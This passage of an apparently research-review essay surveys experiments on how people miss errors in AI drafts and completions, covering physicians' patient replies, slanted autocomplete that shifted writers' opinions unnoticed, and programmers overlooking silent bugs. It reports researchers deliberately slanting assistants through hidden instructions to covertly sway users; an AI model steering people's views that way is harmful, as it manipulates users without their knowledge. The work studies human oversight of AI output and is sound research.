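At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each fault, and on average they missed the faults in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

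Most of these faults could be caught without a web search. The misspelt name was on the page, and the patients' messages described the warning signs to people with medical training. This suggests that people can miss errors even when everything they need is in front of them, although they often caught them in the maze experiments. One difference is that a wrong route visibly crossed a wall, whereas a reply about a stomach bug can be sensible in every sentence and still leave out the urgent advice. The physician has to think about the patient's message independently to notice the omission, and a finished reply makes this easy to skip.

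Still, neither account of the study mentions a comparison group, and in both, all the physicians worked from AI drafts. Some of them might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft. The study therefore shows that physicians often fail to correct faulty drafts, but not that the drafts caused the failures, or that physicians would have missed fewer faults if the same text had been in a separate window. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

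The simulation may also differ from a working hospital, where clinicians can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used such drafts in real-world pilots. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts that clinicians used contained fewer errors than those they discarded.

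*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found similar trouble with subtle errors among beginners revising AI-written audio descriptions, which describe videos for people who can't see them. Most left some of these errors in place, especially errors about where things were. One draft, for example, described a hand-drawn circle as being around the centre of a neuron when it surrounded a different part.

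Another draft mentioned chili sauce, which the model had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editing screen didn't show that description, so editors couldn't directly check where the detail came from. An in-place tool can create this problem whenever the model uses material that the user doesn't see.

### Mistakes that are easy to see

Spelling and grammar mistakes make a simpler test, because a fluent writer can catch them by reading. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. Pressing Tab showed up to five continuations, and the researchers had a model insert a mistake into two of every five.

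All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. Some avoided those suggestions, and others accepted them and then corrected the text. In a pilot with eight people, participants tended to avoid flawed suggestions, which made up 40% of those offered but only 22% of those accepted in one group and 11% in the other.

That is much better than the InkSync participants did with false facts. The difference fits the prediction that people catch errors they can see but miss those they would have to look up. But the cover letter tool also made errors unusually easy to avoid, because writers could choose another continuation from the list. InkSync usually offered one version of an edit, so participants who rejected a false recommendation had to do without it or ask again.

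Rismani and colleagues mainly tested whether understanding the tool would make people more careful. Half of the participants watched a video about how to use it, and the other half watched a longer video that also explained how the tool generated suggestions. Those who saw the explanation wrote letters with more language errors and accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers suggest that understanding the tool may have made people trust it too much.

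This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The pilot result was in the opposite direction, as the suggestions accepted by the group that received the explanation included fewer flawed ones. In the main experiment, only 42% of that group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, although a statistical check found no significant effect of native language. The study does show that people can know a tool makes mistakes, have the skill to spot them, and still leave some in a letter they have reason to care about.

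### How much of a draft people change

Researchers can still measure how much people edit when the text has no planted errors. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), 120 people played legislators' staff and answered three letters from constituents. Forty wrote without help. Another 40 could type "@" to see five suggested sentences from GPT-3 and insert one. The last 40 could press a button that loaded a complete draft into the editor.

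| | No help | Sentence suggestions | Ready-made draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for all three replies | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Share of the final text from the model | None | 51% | 76% |
| Average length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |

People with ready-made drafts sent 31 of 120 replies (25.8%) without changing them, and threw out the draft completely only twice. People with sentence suggestions were more selective, accepting about 61% of suggestions that responded to a highlighted part of the letter and 37% of those that continued their own text.

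These results don't establish that people check complete drafts less. Participants rewrote less when given complete drafts, but nobody knows how many of the drafts contained an error worth fixing. They also saved time, but that may be mostly because they didn't have to compose a reply. The letters averaged 97 words and the drafts 74. Most people can read a letter and its draft in under a minute, and participants spent nearly three minutes on each reply, so they had time to read everything.

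Fu and colleagues also asked 1,000 other people to rate how helpful and reasonable the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies based on a ready-made draft scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for GPT-3's unedited drafts and 0.57 for replies that people wrote alone. Editing may therefore have improved the drafts. But the raters judged how a reply came across, so their scores are a poor measure of whether its claims about a policy were true. The comparison also provides little evidence about separate chats, because both kinds of suggestion appeared in the editor.

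People edited even less in a larger and more recent experiment, reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In it, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, notes or own writing. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small.

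People left about 77% of the paragraphs unchanged, compared with 26% of the drafts in the study by Fu and colleagues, but neither figure measures how often people missed errors. Newer models may write drafts that need fewer changes. The tasks also differed, because the British participants only had to recognise their own opinion, which the model had often taken from their notes.

The physicians' results show that people can edit a draft and still miss its fault. For each faulty draft, at most 45% of the physicians sent it unchanged, but at least 65% left the fault in, so at least 20% edited the draft without correcting the fault. A hospital that counted only unedited replies would have overlooked those cases.

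## Experiments with autocomplete and writers' opinions

Inline completions that argue for one side of an issue change what people write and, to a smaller degree, the opinions they report afterwards. Most participants in these experiments didn't notice the slant. In one experiment, the completions had more effect than a list of the AI's arguments that other participants read before writing. This comes close to showing that text has more influence because it appears at the cursor. But these experiments can't measure how often people miss errors, because opinions aren't right or wrong the way facts are.

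### An assistant that takes sides

The basic design comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant continued their sentence in grey text, and each press of Tab accepted one more word.

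The researchers slanted the assistant with hidden instructions. Half its users saw suggestions praising social media, and the other half saw suggestions criticising it. A single instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model's suggestions matched the views of writers who argued firmly for the other side. The researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the writer had begun.

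The judges also rated the finished posts. People who wrote alone called social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to call it good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to call it bad. Convenience explains some of this, since the people who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time for the five sentences required, still moved about half as far. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's text and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

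In a survey after the writing task, 35% of people who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to an answer, so they could compare the randomly assigned groups but couldn't measure how any one person's opinion changed.

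People examined text more closely when they disagreed with it. Only 10% of those who shared the suggestions' slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. People who disagreed also accepted fewer suggestions. If the same is true of factual errors, people should be most likely to miss those that fit what they already believe.

Earlier experiments with slanted suggestions mostly involved reviews. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes work by Arnold and colleagues, who found that people wrote more positive or more negative reviews depending on the slant of the predictive text. It also cites Dhillon and colleagues, who found that suggestions influenced opinions more when they were a paragraph long. A ready-made draft might therefore sway people more than completions do, even though both appear in the document.

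### The same arguments as a list

The comparison group in the social media experiment saw no AI text, so the experiment didn't test whether placement mattered. Participants might have changed their minds after reading the same arguments anywhere. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the slant was already present in people's first sentences and didn't grow as they wrote.

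Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, tested the question directly in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw GPT-3.5 completions of about 24 words that favoured testing. A third group had no completions but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave opinions on testing and on unrelated topics, which disguised the purpose of the study.

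On a five-point scale, people who had seen the completions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. The completions also had a stronger effect than the list. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. The information may still explain a good part of it, depending on how far the list alone moved people, but Dolan gives no figure for this.

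The two groups differed in more than where the text appeared:

| | Completions | List |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At the cursor, inside the essay | Outside the essay |
| Timing | While the person was writing | Before the person started |
| Exposure | Repeated as the person typed | One list |
| Content | Continued the person's own text | The same whatever the person wrote |
| Use | Tab inserted the text | No key to insert it |

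Any of these could explain the stronger effect. Someone who reads a list may have forgotten half of it by the second paragraph, while someone using autocomplete keeps seeing the arguments. Researchers could isolate the effect of placement by showing the same completions at the same moments in a panel beside the essay. The list also doesn't represent a separate chat well, because people can ask a chat for arguments halfway through an essay and copy the answer.

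Accepting completions doesn't seem to be essential to the shift in opinion. About 30% of the people who saw completions accepted none, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to accept nothing, they may have differed from the average participant from the start. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably began further from the AI's position, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

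Acceptance rates can understate autocomplete's influence, because a writer can reject every suggestion and still finish with a different opinion.

The second experiment fixed a weakness of the earlier design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied completions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and GPT-4 suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with these completions moved towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't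 shift.

About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift in opinion may have faded within days.

They also couldn't say why it happened. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the one-sided arguments easier to recall. The first two explanations require people to have written something slanted, which they can do in their own words even if they accept no suggestions.

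### Warnings about the slant

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the slant if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about it before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it shows that a general warning doesn't solve the problem.

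People who get a general warning know that the assistant is slanted, but they still have to work out which sentences are affected and what a fair version would look like. InkSync's warnings about new facts did help, and they appeared beside particular edits. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether warnings about bias also need to appear beside the suggestions.

A different kind of notice did change behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short personal pieces with AI suggestions. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the finished text by an average of 20%.

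The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, not whether their opinions shifted. Someone might accept less text after a notice and still absorb the ideas in it. Using less text also doesn't show better judgement. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to the values on the chart, so people may have rejected much harmless text.

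### Asking "Do I agree?"

*Reactive Writers* gives the most detailed account of how slanted completions get into people's writing. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. They replayed each person's session and paused it at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, so the logs can help explain that experiment's result but don't independently confirm it.

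The researchers describe three stages, in the first of which suggestions capture the writer's attention. When people paused to work out their next sentence, a complete one appeared before they had finished thinking. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same person started typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

In the logs, people with the assistant had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers also simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people who wrote alone, and found that they would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. They take the difference, about 40 seconds, as the minimum time people spent evaluating suggestions. On average, 31% of the text came from the assistant, but people who had it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote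 alone.

So most people probably read the grey text before accepting it. The problem lies more in how they judged it at the second stage, inclusion by agreement. They asked whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought, and often it was enough that the suggestion didn't contradict them. One person had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The polished prose persuaded others, one of whom took it as a sign that the writer had researched the subject.

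Agreeing with a suggestion is a poor test of whether its facts are correct. The travel clerk may well agree that a museum would suit the customer even though the museum is closed.

Writers could also start checking less within a single short essay. Two of the 19 said they read the early suggestions in full and then came to trust the assistant, and one said that after about four sentences they were pressing Tab without reading to the end. Three others instead became steadily more annoyed. There are too few interviews to tell which reaction is more common, but the first is what one would expect if a run of acceptable suggestions makes people think errors are less likely.

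In the third stage, people shortened the text, swapped in words they would normally use and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the underlying idea. One person softened a suggestion that social media was good for society overall by removing the word "overall". An editing log would record this as a correction, even though the writer was still discussing the assistant's point.

Even suggestions that writers rejected could influence what they wrote. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), 14 people reviewed films with slanted completions from GPT-2, an older model. One reviewer rejected a suggestion that praised a film's writing, then called the writing weird, and explained that seeing the word "writing" had prompted the comment. The reviewers kept ideas they had already formed, though they sometimes gave up their own wording for the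 model's. This suggests that people are more open to influence when they haven't yet decided what to say. Naaman told Science News that he has a personal rule of writing down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

### How closely essays followed the suggestions

To measure how suggestions influenced essay content, *Reactive Writers* used a language model to sort suggestions and essays into 20 topics. It then compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the finished essays, separately for the two assistants. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays.

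Across all the topics, each extra percentage point in the suggestions was associated with an extra 0.64 percentage points in the essays, and the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation. The link was weaker but still clear in the words people typed themselves, where each extra point was associated with an extra 0.24 points and the suggestions accounted for 51% of the variation.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that an individual writer would write about it by 3.97, and the odds that they would do so in their own words by 1.65. For example, if 20% of people would have raised a topic without seeing a suggestion about it, these figures correspond to about 50% raising it after seeing one, and about 29% raising it in their own words.

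The figures for individuals probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the writer also influences the assistant. Completions continue what the writer has just typed, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

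The writers felt in control throughout. Several said they could reject a suggestion, or accept it and change it later, and for that reason one writer was comfortable with having drifted from a neutral position. This supports the idea that text in an editor feels provisional, though the interviews don't show how often writers changed the suggestions they had accepted.

The feeling was also partly accurate, since nobody had to accept anything. But people could only judge the ideas the assistant offered, which wouldn't reveal what it had left out. The physicians who reviewed drafts with missing safety advice had a similar problem.

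### Opinions without an answer key

The experiments by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues show that AI assistants influenced people without their noticing, which is different from people failing to catch an error. Someone who reads an argument for standardised testing and finds it convincing hasn't made a mistake. To call the result an error, researchers would have to know what the person really thinks and show that the text says something else. The assistants were also slanted on purpose, and much more heavily than an ordinary product is likely to be.

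*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* partly addresses both objections. The British participants each wrote a paragraph of their own before editing text from ordinary models, so their own paragraph can serve as a rough reference for checking the edited text. Other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions, even after the writers had edited those versions.

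Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. Yet writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better, so their own paragraph may not always have been more accurate. In a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up notices about these distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text. This suggests that warnings can fail even when the AI's text isn't deliberately slanted. However, the study used ready-made drafts and didn't test the same paragraphs in a separate chat.

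Ordinary models can also shift opinions toward neutrality. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. The British study may have found stronger opinions instead because its models had to express a position the writer had already stated, while the American writers could leave the position to the model.

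The link with heavy use may not be causal, because participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm view may have relied on it more. Participants also used the model through conversation, so the result doesn't suggest that text must appear at the cursor to affect what people argue.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and found some changes that were plainly errors. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for the cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, so the reason contradicted the conclusion. The students never reviewed these revisions, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed.

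Researchers could test whether writers notice when an edit reverses an opinion they expressed, because the original draft shows what the sentence should say. They could ask people to write an argument, then return it with grammar corrections and the meaning of one sentence reversed. Half the participants would see the corrections as suggested edits in the document, and half would get the corrected text in a separate chat. The miss rate would be the share of reversed sentences that remained in the final version.

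## Experiments with programmers and faulty code

Programmers can test a model's output by running it, but they still let many errors through. In an experiment with 36 people whose AI agent edited their code directly, participants failed to fix 61% of the errors that automatic checks didn't catch. Everyone used the same interface, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have checked the same code better in a separate chat. Two other studies compared inline completions with chat, but they measured effort, speed and the finished work, not how many of the model's errors people caught.

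### An agent that edits the file

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted output without looking at it closely. Participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the tool had done well for a while. Some did this on purpose, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

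One interviewee said that coding agents, unlike older tools that required copying and pasting, involve no going back and forth, so "you do not think". This fits the idea that copying and pasting keeps people involved. But these agents also revise their own work, which may matter more than where the code appears.

The researchers recruited people with at least basic skills in the programming language Python. Each person had six short tasks, such as working out members' bills. They asked the agent to write a function (a piece of a program that does one job), and it put the code straight into the file. They could read and change the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before handing in their work, they had to get it to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

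The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent error, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. They readily dealt with the visible errors, but they couldn't submit their work until the checks passed, so their handling of those errors is weak evidence that they checked carefully.

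The InkSync participants needed a web search to spot many of the false travel tips, but these programmers had the requirements, the code and a way to run it. They still missed nearly as large a share of the errors as the physicians who reviewed draft replies. Both the programmers and the physicians had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with the output.

### A refund that never reaches the bill

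In the billing task, the function was supposed to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too, so a member who had received a full refund still had the original charge on the bill. This table uses invented amounts to show which tests would have exposed the error.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total | Error exposed? |
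|---|---|---|---|
| $50 approved charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved charge, $20 cancelled charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved charge, $50 refund | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The requirements mention cancellations, so testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but the agent handled those correctly. Only testing a refund exposes the error, and the participant then has to realise that the total should be zero. A participant could also find the error by reading the code.

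Nine of the 12 people who had this error fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the error in a task about merging overlapping class times, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If one class ended at 10:00 and another began in the same room at that time, the program merged them into a single class. People testing a billing function will probably think to try a refund, but few would think to try back-to-back classes.

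The overall miss rate of 61% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. It would have been 25% if every error had been as easy to find as the missing refund, and 92% if every error had been as hard as the merged classes.

### Where checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. The researchers reviewed messages, test runs and edits to see how far each person got, and their counts account for all 43 misses.

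| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but failed to fix it | 4 |

Participants had the most trouble thinking of the right test. In about two-thirds of the cases where they missed the error, they never tested for a specific problem. Those who produced evidence of the error fixed it in 26 of 35 cases.

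In the cost-benefit account of checking, a check is worth *p* × *d* × *L*. Rerunning an example that contains no refund cannot reveal the billing error, so *d* is zero for that error. The rerun still takes time, and it can leave the person feeling that they have checked. An interface that only encourages people to check more could fail for the same reason.

Several people also had the agent do the checking. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, and another pasted in the instructions and told it to handle unusual cases. This can work, but the person still needs to know what the tests leave out. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same. They tried it and found that the program didn't.

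After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the next three, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The share who did extra checking stayed at about 92%, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better tests and reading the results more accurately. Suspicion may also have played a part, as one person who had failed a task without realising it said that this suggested a trap in the questions. Programmers at work seldom learn of their mistakes so quickly.

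More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### Confidence, time and recent failures

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the error or missed it, so asking programmers whether they are sure would do little to identify missed errors.

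Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But a person who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes making the repair. Yet people spent longer on the class times than on the bills and caught far fewer errors. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the error and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Anyone measuring attention by keystrokes could mistake this for inattention.

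Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that one success was enough to restore trust, but they call the evidence preliminary because the 11 cases came from only six people.

Another reason for doubt is that people fixed about 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure. If a failure makes people more alert and the effect then fades, their success rate should fall back to roughly that level, not to 9%, so the 9% is probably partly chance.

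People may catch more or fewer errors at work than they did in this experiment. Half of the code that passed the automatic checks contained an error, far more than a useful tool would produce, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But nothing depended on these small programs, and one participant said they would check more if the stakes were high.

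### Wrong lines at the cursor

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave 55 first-year programming students an hour to solve a standard exercise with a tool that suggested one line of code whenever they paused. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students passed this hidden test if they ignored the wrong line or immediately changed or deleted it, and failed if they accepted it and left it alone.

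Students who pressed Tab on a larger share of suggestions also failed more of the hidden tests. The correlation was strong, at 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. But part of it is automatic, because a student who accepts more suggestions will tend to accept more of the planted errors, even if they are no worse at judging code. To find out whether frequent users of Tab are worse at judging code, the researchers would need to compare how often each student accepted wrong lines and right ones. The paper doesn't report this comparison or an average miss rate.

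Students who waited longer before responding to suggestions tended to fail fewer tests, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and could be due to chance in a group of this size.

Accepting planted errors was also only weakly linked to how well the finished program worked (−0.17). A student can accept a bad line, run the program, see it fail and go back to fix it. Students who responded to suggestions quickly tended to run their code more often, and Hutchison and colleagues think some of them may have been using those runs to check it. Programmers can therefore postpone checking more safely than the travel clerk can, except when an error is silent and the program appears to work.

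Developers often reconsider what they have taken from a model. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work on their own or open-source projects for an hour each. The developers later undid, redid or discarded about 29% of the actions that involved a model. The researchers judged that more than half of those actions showed a cognitive bias, such as a preference for instant gratification. They were assessing the developers' reasoning, so this result doesn't show how many errors the developers missed.

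### Where programmers look

Eye tracking can record how long people look at code, which measures reading more directly than the time before they press a key. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, tracked the eyes of 15 students as they programmed the game Minesweeper. The students worked with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which offered inline completions. They also worked with a human partner, taking turns typing and watching.

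Programmers looked at each word or symbol for an average total of 585 milliseconds when they used Copilot, 696 when they typed alongside a human partner, and 664 when they watched the partner type. Five programmers who rated code samples without knowing their source did not find the Copilot code noticeably easier to read.

Al Madi saw this as a possible sign of automation bias, and observed some students accepting suggestions with little or no inspection. But the study didn't count missed errors, and a human partner may talk about the code, which would make people look at it longer whether or not they were checking it.

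*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both how participants looked at code and how they fixed it. This is the experiment Jarmak cites on telling people when code comes from a model. The participants, mostly students, had to check and repair three programs containing the same Copilot code with the same 12 bugs, including one that gave a lion feathers instead of fur.

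The participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others. They also spent about 23% longer looking at the material. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model wrote the code.

Even the better group left about four in ten bugs unfixed, although finding and fixing them was the whole task. Inattention during writing can't explain this, because the code was already in the file when they started. Some bugs were probably too hard to find or fix in the 20 minutes allowed for each program. Miss rates from other programming experiments will also include some bugs like these, wherever the code appears.

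*GazeCopilot* (2025) describes several other eye-tracking studies, including one by Prather and colleagues in which AI output more easily misled students who had little confidence in their own abilities. If this is right, the people most likely to want an assistant's help may also be the least able to check its output.

### Comparisons with chat and with no assistant

Two older experiments on computer security reached different conclusions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found that students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at most 10% more often than students without one.

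The two studies used different tasks, and both relied on models that are now several generations old. Comparing an assistant with no assistant also combines how often the model writes insecure code with how often the user fails to notice it. Neither result can show whether an assistant inside the editor is riskier than a separate chat.

A newer experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews a paper of the same name by Fan, Liu and colleagues. They gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared inline completions, a chat, a more structured way of prompting the model, and no AI. All the interfaces used the same model, so a more capable model couldn't explain any difference between them. According to the review, AI help reduced workload, saved time and made the finished code more accurate, with different trade-offs for each interface.

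The review gives no separate results for inline completions and chat, so it doesn't show which led to more accurate code. Even if it did, that wouldn't prove people checked the code better, because they might ask a chat for a whole solution and an inline tool for the next line, and the model might make fewer mistakes with one kind of request.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) compared Copilot's chat with its inline completions in a field study of developers. Developers who used only the chat were more likely to complete a task than those who didn't use Copilot. Inline completions, alone or combined with chat, had no clear effect on task completion.

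This mildly favours chat, but it doesn't show that chat beat inline completions. One of them can differ clearly from no assistance while the other doesn't, even when the gap between the two is small. An earlier report from what appears to be the same project, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), drew its tasks from a standard set of coding problems. Completing such a problem requires working code, but a developer can do so without checking the model's output if the model makes no mistakes.

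A better test could reuse the materials from *Looks Fine to Me*. Researchers could give everyone the same functions and silent errors, but apply the code to the file for half of the participants and show it in a chat for the rest. With two silent errors per person, the study would need at least 85 people per group to reliably detect a difference between miss rates of 61% and 46%.

### The effort of checking

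Coding assistants replace some of the work of writing code with checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, describes this as a move from doing to supervising. If checking is tiring, people may do it less well as the day goes on.

Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure this burden with an index they call verification load. According to the CHI 2026 map, the index combines failures, the time until the code first compiles (is ready to run), repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and the index statistically accounted for part of the increase.

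Pausing to work out whether refunds are handled properly raises a person's score on such an index, but so does being stuck. Someone who accepts everything unread may score low until something breaks. The index may therefore be a reasonable measure of how hard people are working, but it doesn't measure well how carefully they check. The tasks were also short, so they don't show whether a tired programmer misses more errors after a full day.

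Studies differ on whether AI help reduces workload. Developers in the Copilot field study reported a lower workload when they used either inline completions or chat, but not when they used both. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased workload, for both short and long programs and for people at every level of experience. It attributes the increase to people having to compare the AI's account of the code with their own, in addition to understanding the code itself.

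The difference may come from the kind of work. An assistant that writes code can save more time on typing and looking things up than it takes to check the output. Someone trying to understand existing code still has to work through it themselves, so the AI's explanation adds to their reading.

People may accept the extra effort of checking when they are responsible for the result. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to check the output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". In the cost-benefit rule, accountability raises *L*, the loss the developer expects if an error gets through, so more checks are worth doing.

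Programmers can also use the time an assistant saves to check its work. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people with AI help finished the earlier stages of a programming task sooner and had more time to verify and debug. Of the 16 who let the AI write the code, 11 spent that stage manually checking whether it was good and followed the approach they had in mind. But the study doesn't show how many errors they caught, and the programmers who missed the silent errors had usually done some extra checking too.

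## Records from tools in everyday use

Programmers reject most inline completions but approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do. Neither habit shows how well they check, because companies' records of ordinary use rarely show which outputs were wrong. The records are evidence against the idea that people passively accept whatever a model produces. But one kind of checking clearly declined at a company where AI came to write most of the code. The share of changes that drew a written comment from a colleague fell by almost half.

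### What a log of suggestions contains

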